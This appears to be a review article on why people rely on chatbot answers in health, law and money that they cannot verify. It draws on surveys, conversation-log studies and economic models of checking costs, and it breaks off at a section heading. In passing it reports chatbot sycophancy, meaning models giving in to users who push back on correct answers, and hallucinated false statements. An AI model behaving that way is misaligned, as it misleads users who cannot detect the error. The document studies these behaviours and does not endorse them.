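# Reliance on Chatbots for Answers Users Cannot Check

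## Relying on an answer you cannot check

Chatbots are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language, using large language models trained on enormous bodies of text. People now ask them questions they once took to a search engine, a reference book or a knowledgeable friend. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that people frequently use these models for personal or highly specialised advice. Someone might ask about a symptom, a lease or a debt, and often knows too little to tell a good answer from a bad one. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem.

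Suppose an electrician asks a chatbot two questions in one evening: whether she can use a 30-amp breaker on a circuit wired in 14-gauge copper, and whether her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can have ibuprofen for his knee. The chatbot answers yes to both, with a paragraph of reasons each time, and is wrong both times. A 30-amp breaker lets through enough current to overheat wire that thin, and taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The electrician rejects the first answer immediately because she knows how much current 14-gauge wire can carry, but she doesn't know enough about the drugs to check the second. Both answers call a dangerous combination safe and read equally well, so nothing in the second gives her a reason to phone a pharmacist.

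### The vocabulary

Reliance means adopting a chatbot's answer or acting on it. Researchers distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that the two can differ, since someone short of time may rely on an answer they only half trust. Overreliance means adopting a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues extend the term to handing over a decision that one ought to keep, but cases are easier to count under the narrower definition, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also uses. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting a correct answer. Researchers study it less, but *The Decision to Verify* warns that it can do as much harm.

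A lay user is someone without training in the field they are asking about. The electrician is a lay user when she asks about warfarin, and so is a cardiologist who asks about a lease. A question is high-stakes if acting on a wrong answer could cause serious or hard-to-reverse harm, as it could for both of the electrician's questions.

Verification means testing an answer against something other than how convincing it sounds. Rereading the answer slowly does not count, though it may feel like checking. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about fifty papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, reports that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. The verification cost is the time, money and knowledge it takes to find out whether an answer is right. *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes verification in practice as cross-checking sources, consulting a second model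 or asking a local expert. Unreliable connections, expensive mobile data and paywalls on good references all raise the verification cost. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a given user would recognise as wrong. It depends on both the user and the subject, so an electrician may have a high rate for wiring and a very low one for drug interactions.

In preference training, developers collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better, then adjust the chatbot towards the kind of answers people prefer. They usually do this by training a second model to imitate those judgments and score the chatbot's answers. Many people call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters cannot mark an answer down for an error they cannot see. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts support.

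Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Such a model can still make many mistakes, provided its stated confidence is low where it makes them. A model that is right nearly all the time can be badly calibrated if it gives its few wrong answers with the same certainty as the rest.

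### Three claims in one sentence

The statement that people rely on chatbots most when they are least able to check the answers combines three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that people ask chatbots questions whose answers they cannot check more often than questions whose answers they can. Testing this requires surveys or conversation records, plus some measure of what each person already knew, which conversation records rarely contain. A second claim is that people accept answers more readily in unfamiliar subjects. To test this, researchers need to compare how often people accept answers in subjects they know and subjects they do not. The third claim is that people miss more errors in unfamiliar subjects. Researchers can show this only if they know which answers are wrong.

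A person who accepts fewer answers can still accept more wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in ten is wrong. An expert accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while a wary lay user, who cannot tell them apart, accepts 70% of both. The expert accepts 87.5% of all answers and the lay user only 70%, yet out of every hundred answers the expert accepts two wrong ones and the lay user seven. A survey showing that people are cautious about medical answers would therefore not establish whether they catch the wrong ones. Acceptance is also hard to measure. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, a simple acceptance rate counts people who already agreed with the answer, which is why some experimenters count only the people who changed their minds.

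The claim that people ask chatbots about unfamiliar things is partly trivial, since people ask questions because they do not know the answers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats it as a fact that people in a specialised world must keep turning to experts for guidance in fields where they are novices.

This is only partly true, because people also use chatbots for work they understand well, such as code in a language they write every day. People can also be able to check an answer they didn't know. Someone who has forgotten a word, for example, will recognise it on sight. Passi and colleagues give the example of a maze. If an AI replies only that there is a way through, the user must solve the maze to check, but if it draws the route, the user can trace it. The warfarin answer gives the user no comparable way to check it. The interesting version of the claim is therefore about questions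 whose answers users still cannot check once they have them, and we cannot tell how many of those there are from a tally of topics alone.

### The case for relying anyway

Relying on an answer one cannot check can still be reasonable. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He opens with a list of things he believes without possessing the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that when an expert has investigated a matter and holds the evidence, a layperson with good reason to think so also has good reason to believe what the expert says, even if the layperson could not carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or follow the reasoning. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would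 become. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested opinions.

He admits that a layperson can spot only the more obvious quacks, because confirming a suspicion about a doctor generally takes a doctor's knowledge. Asking a second doctor helps, but the layperson then depends on that doctor too. Goldman thinks laypeople can assess experts better than this suggests. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was present and how good the witness's eyesight is. Similarly, a chatbot user could in principle learn the chatbot's record on questions of the same kind without being able to judge any single answer.

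Such a record supports strong conclusions. Passi and colleagues quote an example in which a person is historically right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, relying on the AI is surely the sensible policy, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. The outcome on that occasion would count as overreliance, although the user followed the right strategy. Both descriptions could fit the electrician's evening, depending on how often the chatbot is right about medicines and what she would have done without it. Refusing good advice can also do harm. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised study of complex case histories in which ChatGPT alone reasoned better about diagnoses than doctors who could use it. Models have improved a great deal since then, which strengthens the case for relying on them.

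Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that users should defer by default to a more reliable AI system, but hold back in four circumstances: the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has relevant information that the system plausibly did not consider. He considers the view that users should replace their own reasons with the system's verdict, since mixing in weaker judgment lowers accuracy, but rejects it partly because AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that reveal when a human expert is struggling.

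Some of these are more useful to a lay user than others. The electrician can ask a pharmacist and see whether the answers conflict. She may know that her father once had an ulcer and that she never mentioned it. The domain condition is much harder for her to judge, because a general-purpose chatbot answers questions about wiring and warfarin in the same manner and gives no sign of where its competence ends. Ibrahim and colleagues call the result an "illusion of universal competence".

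### Credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem for half a century. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, compare them with more familiar kinds of goods. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them and judge wine by drinking it, but a customer may never be able to judge the quality of a car repair, because they learn only that the car runs again.

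Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain that the seller may do too little, do too much, or do a small job and charge for a large one. A driver whose car starts after the engine is replaced cannot tell whether an adjustment would have been enough. They add that a customer who can make the diagnosis may not face this problem, and they cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. That gap could have other causes, but one would expect it if surgeons recommend fewer doubtful operations to people who can recognize them.

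Chatbot advice is often like a credence good for lay users, who cannot judge its quality even after using it, and like an ordinary purchase for experts, who can. Suppose the father takes the ibuprofen, his knee improves and he does not bleed. The chatbot's medical advice now seems good to the electrician, who cannot tell that he was lucky.

The comparison is imperfect because the economics is mostly about fraud, while honest error is the larger worry with a chatbot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave aside differences in how well experts diagnose. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) offers the closest parallel to overcharging, applying the idea to how providers charge for the text a model produces. Still, the remedies used with other experts show what protections chatbot users lack. Repair shops give warranties, doctors swear an oath, and many countries separate the person who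 prescribes a drug from the person who profits by selling it. Chatbot providers, as Sadeddine and colleagues observe, tend to state in their terms of service that the user is responsible for the output.

Buyers of human expertise also gain from the mere possibility of a check. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) finds in a theoretical model that buyers gain nothing when verification is prohibitively expensive, but that at moderate cost buyer and expert can both gain, because the expert's recommendation becomes more credible. A mechanic may behave better if a customer seems likely to ask for the old part, but the chance that a user will call a pharmacist does not improve a chatbot's answer about warfarin.

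### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check a given answer comes down to a comparison. Checking pays when

P(wrong) × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

where P(wrong) is the probability that the answer is wrong, the detection rate is the chance that this user's check would expose the error, and the loss is what acting on the error would cost. All the figures that follow are illustrative.

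Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and acting on a wrong one costs $500. An informed user who would catch 80% of errors gains an average of 0.05 × 0.80 × $500 = $20 from a check, while a lay user who would catch 10% gains $2.50. If a check takes $5 worth of each user's time, only the informed user should check. At that cost, checking is worthwhile for the informed user when more than $125 is at stake, but for the lay user only when more than $1,000 is. The person who most needs protection from errors therefore has the least reason to check, and declining to do so is not lazy or gullible.

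Under the rule, this check is not worthwhile for lay users, but others still can be. The electrician's difficulty is with the checks she can do alone. If a call to a pharmacist costs her $10 in time and trouble but would expose 90% of errors, it is worth $22.50 and she should make it.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller version for employees who hand tasks to an AI. Its "verification surplus" includes the same factors, but also accounts for the fact that a worker who catches an error has to redo the task and may fail. This adds to the disadvantage of lay users, who are less likely to notice a wrong answer and, when they do, less likely to find the right one.

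People follow the rule to some extent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants adopted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Explanations that made the AI's answer easier to check also reduced overreliance on hard mazes, but made no difference on easy ones. These results are decent evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. The studies did not test the detection rate, because anyone willing to trace a path through a maze can see where it ends.

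Users also do not know P(wrong), so they have to guess it, and those who never check have poor evidence to guess from. In the simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), an agent learns the truth about an AI's answer only by verifying it, while unverified use gives a noisier and more favorable impression. This is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding about people, but it is a natural one for credence goods. Advertised accuracy can also make users too optimistic. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which deals with AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks, warns that optimistic benchmark figures can lead users to check less or stop checking.

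In a model from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), underestimating an AI's error rate loses more time than overestimating it. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per task, counting the later damage, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers checking another AI's drafts, so the results apply to people only by analogy. Reviewers whose instructions gave a falsely low error rate looked up far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

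### Why better models need not remove the problem

These problems fade as models improve if the user and the questions stay the same, but either can change. The table shows how many errors go unnoticed per 1,000 answers, again with illustrative numbers.

| | User catches 80% of errors | User catches 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of answers wrong | 20 missed | 90 missed |
| 5% of answers wrong | 10 missed | 45 missed |

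In both columns, the better model halves the number of errors that users miss. But users who ask the weaker model about things they know (top left) miss 20 errors in 1,000 answers, while users who ask the better model about things they do not know (bottom right) miss 45. If people move from the first situation to the second, they act on more than twice as many errors even though the model makes half as many.

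In Lijo's model, it is rational for a worker who knows the AI's true error rate to check less as that rate falls. The worker eases off just enough to keep the number of missed errors constant, until checking is no longer worthwhile, so a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate. In the table, that worker's detection rate would fall from 80% to 60%, with 20 errors missed both times. For missed errors to rise from 20 to 45, users would also have to overestimate the model or start asking it questions further from what they know. Huang and colleagues show that quality can fall even when nobody misjudges anything, because a more capable AI can tempt workers who are poor at checking to hand over tasks they used to do themselves. In that model, the employer bears the loss. The worker is never worse off for having the AI, and the same would hold for a rational person asking on their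 own behalf.

If fewer than 2% of a model's answers are wrong, even a user who notices no errors accepts fewer than 20 wrong answers in every 1,000. At that error rate, users are better off with the better model whatever they ask, provided that they do not also ask more often or stake more on each answer.

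## What surveys and interviews say about what people ask and what they check

Surveys bear most directly on whether people ask chatbots things they cannot check, although pollsters usually record the topic of a question and not what the person already knew about it. Surveys offer only hints about whether people accept answers more readily in unfamiliar subjects. They cannot establish whether people miss more errors in those subjects, because nobody can report an error they did not notice.

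### Who asks about health, law, money and personal matters

About half of American adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Among users, 86% search for information with a chatbot, 42% get medical advice, 40% get diet and fitness information and 20% look for emotional support or advice. Chatbots also help 38% of employed adults with tasks at work. That is about 22% of all adults, close to the 20% who use a chatbot for medical advice. So about as many people use chatbots for their work, which they presumably know something about, as for medical questions, which most of them presumably know little about. But the survey counted people rather than questions, so a programmer who asks about code forty times a day and asked about a rash once counts once in each group.

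The estimate for health depends heavily on the wording. For another Pew report, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether they had used a chatbot for any of eight specific health reasons, and 34% had. Four months of growth probably explains little of the gap between 20% and 34%. Someone who asks a chatbot what a lab result means may not think of that as getting medical advice. In a poll of 1,343 American adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 32% had used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year.

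A quarter of the adults in the June survey use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and similar shares use them to understand lab results, treatments or a doctor's diagnosis. Fifteen percent use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. A patient who asks about a diagnosis can compare the chatbot's answer with the doctor's and raise any conflict at the next appointment. But if a chatbot wrongly advises someone against making an appointment, they may never see a doctor who would have caught the mistake.

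British surveys cover law and money, which Pew did not ask about. In September 2025 the consumer organisation Which? asked 2,092 users of AI search tools how often they used the results as a substitute for professional advice. For healthcare, 19% did so often or always, compared with 17% for finance and 13% for law. Among people aged 18 to 34 the figures were 30%, 28% and 22%. A King's College London study also asked about health. Pollsters surveyed 2,093 UK adults for it in March 2026, according to Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*. One in seven had turned to AI instead of their GP (King's Health Partners, 2026). The most common reasons people gave for asking chatbots about health were convenience and curiosity.

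The best figures on law come from people who had a legal problem. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people that the British law reform charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the last two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help, information or advice. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* lists housing, employment, debt, consumer and family problems among their disputes, most of which fall outside the scope of legal aid. Some of these people used a chatbot to check their lawyer's advice.

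Personal matters are harder to count because surveys often group them with other topics. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* gives a single figure, 21%, for adults in Great Britain who get legal, financial or personal advice from AI. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles* summarises interviews in which people mentioned asking AI for advice about a relationship breakup. It is not obvious how someone would check such advice.

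Kikuchi and colleagues found that college graduates and people with higher incomes were more likely to use chatbots for health, just as they are more likely to use chatbots at all. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots mainly attract people who are bad at judging information, although a degree in an unrelated field such as law does not help someone judge medical answers.

Access to a professional probably matters more. In KFF's March poll, 19% of the people who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Among users under 30, those figures were 29% and 38%. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) covers a larger survey by Gallup and West Health, in which 14% of recent users said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit. These people are using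 the chatbot in place of the professional who could best check its answers. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care. That fits the claim that people accept answers more readily when they are less able to check them, but a small difference in trust is weak evidence about how people behaved.

### How many say they check

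*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. The survey preceded an experiment on ways of showing a chatbot's confidence, and several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes a chatbot. Of the respondents, 94.7% said they verified answers some but not all of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. The middle group is too broad to show much about how often people check, since it includes both those who check nearly everything and those who once looked at a list of sources.

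The most common ways to check an answer were looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot provided and reading what others had written about the topic. Respondents were least likely to compare several chatbots or ask a chatbot how confident it was. A lay user can do any of these, but judging search results may take much the same knowledge as judging the original answer.

Respondents were more likely to consider it important to know when a chatbot is not confident if a wrong answer could hurt them. The share was 79% for health or medical advice, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and trips. But only 38.9% said that important or high-stakes subjects motivated them to double-check answers, although some of the others may have had such subjects in mind when they chose accuracy for their own information,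 the most common motive at 58.5%. Warren and colleagues did not ask about checking by topic, so their survey cannot show whether people check medical answers more often than recipes.

On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise, or that fact-checking takes too much time. Warren and colleagues held eight interviews before the survey. One participant said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush. Another had followed links to websites that did not exist.

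A smaller survey found much less checking. Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, how they look for health information. Of the 63 who used chatbots for this, 12 cross-checked the information and 30 followed the advice, so at least 18 followed advice without cross-checking it.

A sample of 63 people is too small for precise estimates. If they were a random sample of chatbot users, 12 out of 63 (19%) would be compatible with a true rate of checking anywhere from about 11% to 30%, and 30 out of 63 (48%) with a true rate of following from about 36% to 60%. The sample is also too small to compare, say, people who asked about medication with people who asked about diet. Nor was it random. People who answer online surveys for money may be unusually comfortable looking things up, or unusually hurried, and the margin of error does not account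 for either possibility.

People were less likely to follow or check advice from chatbots than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Yun and Bickmore interpret the lower rate of following as caution, which suggests that users don't believe everything a chatbot tells them. Caution may also explain some of the missing checks, since people have little reason to verify advice they don't intend to take.

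The two surveys do not really conflict. If every user checked one answer in five, all of them could truthfully say that they check some of the time, but a survey about one particular answer would find that only 20% had checked it. The 20% figure is the relevant one for someone about to take a drug based on a single answer.

A doctor is usually a better check than a web search. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. These figures probably overstate checking, because people also see doctors for treatment, and many would have gone anyway. But not following up isn't always a failure to check, since some questions don't need a doctor.

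Young adults who use AI for physical health are the most likely not to see a doctor afterwards. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for this purpose, and 21% had used it and not followed up with a doctor. That is nearly six in ten of these younger users, compared with about four in ten of all users. Younger people tend to have less serious complaints, which could explain some of the difference, but they were also the users most likely to say that they had no provider or could not get an appointment.

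### What people notice, and what they cannot report

Some people use chatbots while doubting their accuracy. In the survey by DSIT, the UK's science and technology ministry, 74% of adults worried that information from AI might be inaccurate. In Verian's poll, 60% of those who used AI for legal, financial or personal advice had the same concern. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount. Much of the gap between Gallup and KFF may exist because Gallup offered a middle answer, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

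Interviews give a better idea of how people decide that an answer is wrong. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 ChatGPT users in 2024, mostly about gender bias, and asked how they recognised incorrect answers. Most said they could generally tell, especially if they knew the subject. One participant noticed incorrect points on topics they were already researching. Another said they could sometimes tell from odd wording, a method that doesn't work for errors in fluent prose. Others checked Google or relied on intuition.

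This is what one would expect if detection rates fall in unfamiliar subjects. But these are self-reports of ability from a young group recruited largely through university channels, and nobody tested how many errors they could catch. In the interviews, however, one participant usually asked about things they were proficient in, and 17 of the 25 were reluctant to trust ChatGPT with a medical diagnosis when Gaba and colleagues described a hypothetical case. If they acted as they said they would, people like these would rely on ChatGPT least where they were least able to check it.

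People who tell pollsters that they review a chatbot's sources may only be looking at which outlets it cites. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes interviews at Northwestern University with 20 people who use AI to find news. All of them preferred it to going directly to a publisher, although they knew its answers were imperfect. They looked for names such as CNN among the citations and took them as a sign that the answer was sound, often without opening the link. They said they still went to authoritative outlets for high-stakes stories.

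People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they catch errors. In Warren and colleagues' survey, about 45% of respondents were quite or extremely confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and fewer than 5% were not at all confident. In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 American adults, KFF (2026) found that 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true health information from false, compared with 51% of those who used it occasionally or never. Confident people may use chatbots more, or using chatbots may make people more confident.

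Confidence may also have grown. In 2024, KFF found that 56% of adults were not confident they could tell whether information from chatbots was true. By 2026 the share was 44%, though the newer question was specifically about health. Neither poll tested whether people could tell true answers from false ones.

Reports of errors have the same weakness, since people can report only the errors they notice. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% of respondents said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days, and 19% said they had not. Some of the 19% may have asked easy questions, and others may have missed the mistakes. Suppose two people each receive five wrong answers in a month, and the better-informed one would catch 80% of errors while the other would catch 10%. The better-informed person will almost certainly notice at least one, but the other has a 59% chance of noticing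 none and would then sincerely tell a pollster that the chatbot had made no mistakes.

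## What conversation records show

Conversation records show what people typed to a chatbot, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember or will admit to a pollster. Researchers can also count conversations instead of people, which gives more weight to a programmer who asks about code forty times a day than to someone who once asked about a rash. But the records don't show what people do after the chat ends. If a user reads that her father can take ibuprofen, the record looks the same whether she then phones a pharmacist or gives him the drug without checking.

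### Personal decisions

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from March and April 2026. Removing repeat users left about 639,000 conversations, which Claude then sorted. It counted 37,657 of them, or about 6%, as personal guidance, meaning that someone asked what they should do in their own life. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

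Health decisions therefore came up in about 1.6% of the conversations, whereas 42% of American chatbot users told Pew that they get medical advice from chatbots. Much of the gap comes from what each figure counts. Pew asked whether people ever do this, while Anthropic's sample included one conversation per person, on any subject. Anthropic also left out requests for objective information. "Should I give my father ibuprofen for his knee?" would count and "Does ibuprofen interact with warfarin?" presumably would not, though the electrician could act on either answer. So the 6% is a low estimate of how often people ask Claude a question that matters to their own lives.

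The topic of a question is a rough guide to whether the user can check the answer. Someone deciding whether to take a job knows their savings and commute, and someone asking about a quarrel with a partner was there, so both can check at least part of the advice against facts Claude didn't have. Users can usually check less of the advice this way when they ask about health or money, which together make up 38% of the guidance conversations.

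The stakes were high or extremely high in 94% of legal conversations, 82% of those about parenting, 81% about health and 80% about money, according to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), an Indian news report on the study. Anthropic's examples of high-stakes subjects include medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt.

About 22% of people mentioned having sought help from other sources, such as family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is surely higher, since few people have reason to tell a chatbot whom else they have asked. Others said they turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic does not say how many, so KFF's polling is still the better guide to how common this is. ThePrint reports that Claude acknowledged its limits in 72% of very high-stakes conversations, but a reminder to see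 a lawyer does little for someone who has just said they can't afford one.

Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. ThePrint puts the figure for parenting at 7.9%, and those conversations averaged fewer than seven turns, against 22 for relationships. This pattern is consistent with people accepting answers more readily in subjects they know less about. Someone who was present at a quarrel can object to Claude's account of it, while a new parent asking about infant formula may not know enough to object. But the pattern could also arise because people who ask about their relationships often want Claude to take their side, while parents who get a plain, correct answer have no reason to argue. Separating these explanations requires knowing which answers were wrong.

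### Two ways of rating the stakes

Personal guidance is a small part of what people use Claude for. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also covers other uses, drawing on 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. The Stanford researchers had Claude rate each task by how hard a mistake would be to undo, how many people would see the result and how much harm an error could do.

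| Tier | Example | Share of rated tasks | Conversations where the user mainly reworked the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 46% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for one's team | 24% | 49% |
| Consequential | A delicate email to a client | 44% | 60% |
| High stakes | A regulatory filing | 12% | 52% |

The top two tiers hold 56% of the tasks that Claude could rate. Anthropic (2026), which gave Stanford the data under a pilot programme for outside researchers, summarised this as over half of Claude conversations. That is too high, because 34% of conversations contained no task to rate. The top two tiers make up about 37% of all conversations.

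Legal and financial guidance had the highest average, 2.14 on a scale from 0 to 3, and Claude rated about 24% of those conversations as high stakes. Personal health and lifestyle averaged 1.19, below software development at 1.37 and creative work at 1.25. But in Anthropic's guidance study, 81% of health conversations had high stakes.

The two studies define stakes differently. Shao and colleagues instructed Claude to set aside "pure Q&A with no deliverable" as having no task to rate, and their scale gives weight to how many outsiders see the result. A question about warfarin produces no document and concerns one man, so it would probably go unrated, although the answer could put him in hospital. The Stanford figures are therefore good evidence that people bring serious professional work to a chatbot, but we can learn little from them about lay users with medical questions. The peak in legal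 and financial guidance is also ambiguous, because the published figures do not distinguish a solicitor who will read every line of a contract from a shop owner who has never seen one before.

### Why more engagement is not verification

People put more effort into a conversation when the stakes are higher. Shao and colleagues found that conversations averaged 6.5 turns in the lowest-stakes tier and 12.4 in the highest, where users also worded their requests more precisely. The share of conversations in which the user seemed to accept the output as it was fell from 21% to 13%. The real share is probably lower, since people can edit the text after leaving the chat. This is evidence against the idea that people passively accept whatever a chatbot gives them when the stakes are high.

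Some of the extra length may only reflect the size of the task, because a contract takes more turns than a birthday message even if the user scrutinises neither. A user can also revise an answer heavily without testing it. Suppose a tenant asks for a letter demanding her deposit back, and the chatbot cites a deadline from another state's law. She asks for a firmer tone, adds the date she moved out, corrects the landlord's name and gets the letter down to a page. After twelve turns the deadline is still wrong, because all her changes drew on what she already knew, which did not include the law.

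In the highest tier, reworking becomes less common and requests for explanations rise to 21% of conversations, from 11% in the tier below. When Shao and colleagues present this result, they describe users scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that the same shift might weaken human oversight where it matters most. The warning seems more accurate for lay users, because the explanation comes from the same model as the answer and may repeat its mistake. An explanation does help if it gives users something they can test themselves, as the drawn route did in the maze experiments.

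Claude judged that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations. In personal medical guidance, it judged that the AI worked with little or no human input only 4.9% of the time. These figures don't show whether patients supervised the AI closely. The researchers counted a conversation as human-led if the AI needed human input to complete the task, and a patient who lists her symptoms meets that definition whether or not she can judge the diagnosis.

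Even disputing a chatbot's answer can fail as a way to check it. In the guidance study, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they did not. Anthropic has since trained newer models to give in less, but some users will still talk a chatbot out of a correct answer and leave satisfied.

Errors that nobody notices are mostly missing from these counts. Shao and colleagues found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in about half of all conversations. They traced 8.3% of those cases, or about 4% of all conversations, to hallucination (false model output presented as fact). A false statement that the user believes may cause no friction, so the 4% is not an estimate of how often Claude was wrong.

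### How often users question an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) measures acceptance more directly. It pairs 489,283 chatbot answers with whatever the user wrote next. The conversations come from two public collections, one of chats that people shared openly and one of ChatGPT chats that people agreed to release. In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer made a claim or recommendation that someone could check, and the user's reply engaged with it. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of these answers and carried on from the other 71.3%.

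The 28.7% combines checking and challenging, which are different acts. Biswas and Lin count a user's reply as "checking" if it asks for a source or asks whether the chatbot is sure, and as "challenging" if it calls the answer wrong or proposes another. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is hardly verification, since the same model answers. Asking for a source can lead to verification if the user gets one and reads it. In their next reply after checking an answer, users accepted the chatbot's response 44% of the time, checked again 22% of the time and challenged it 17% of the time. The remaining replies did not engage with a checkable claim.

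A challenge is better evidence that the user has noticed a problem, because users usually need some knowledge, a second source or a failed attempt to use the answer before they challenge it. But a user who disputes a correct answer also counts as challenging it.

Users who continue the conversation did not necessarily believe the answer. Someone who looked it up, found it correct and asked a further question would be counted as accepting it. The data also leave out the last answer in every conversation, because an answer is counted only if the user replies. A person who asks one question about ibuprofen, reads the answer and leaves does not appear at all. This gap matters a great deal for practical questions, since the final answer may well be the one people act on.

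Most answers in these records gave users little they could use to check them. Biswas and Lin searched the answers for phrases that invoke an outside authority, such as research, experts or official reports, and found such phrases in 31.9% of the checkable answers. Only 1.33% included a web address. The search was crude, and a reviewer who checked about twenty of the flagged answers found that only two-thirds invoked an authority. Correcting for that lowers the share to about 21%, roughly sixteen times the share with a web address.

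Users may have seen more sources than this suggests, because the saved records for ChatGPT and Gemini do not preserve source lists as separate data. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025, so the figures describe older models. The finding is still worrying given that, in interviews at Northwestern, people took a familiar name among the citations as a sign that an answer was sound. A phrase like "research suggests" may give the same impression without providing a source to open.

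The differences between tasks give some support to the idea that people notice more problems when they can test an answer. Biswas and Lin took the 18,847 conversations with at least five checkable exchanges and selected the tenth in which users questioned the largest share of answers (at least 70.6%). This group included 14.0% of technical help conversations, 12.4% of information-seeking conversations and 5.2% of writing conversations. Someone who follows instructions for fixing a printer soon finds out whether they work and can come back to complain if they don't, while someone who asks for a cover letter has less to dispute.

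Information-seeking conversations fit the pattern less well. Users often cannot try out a fact to see if it is right, yet these conversations were almost as likely as technical ones to be full of questions and objections. People seeking information may ask for sources more, or know more about their subjects than one would guess. Biswas and Lin did not adjust the topic figures for other differences, such as which chatbot people were using, so little can be concluded from a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

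The wording of an answer hardly predicted whether a user would accept, check or challenge it. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features of the answer scored 0.551. Predictions from the opening topic, the purpose of the conversation and how far it had gone scored 0.592. The user's prior knowledge might predict their response better, but neither collection records it.

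### Experts hand over more

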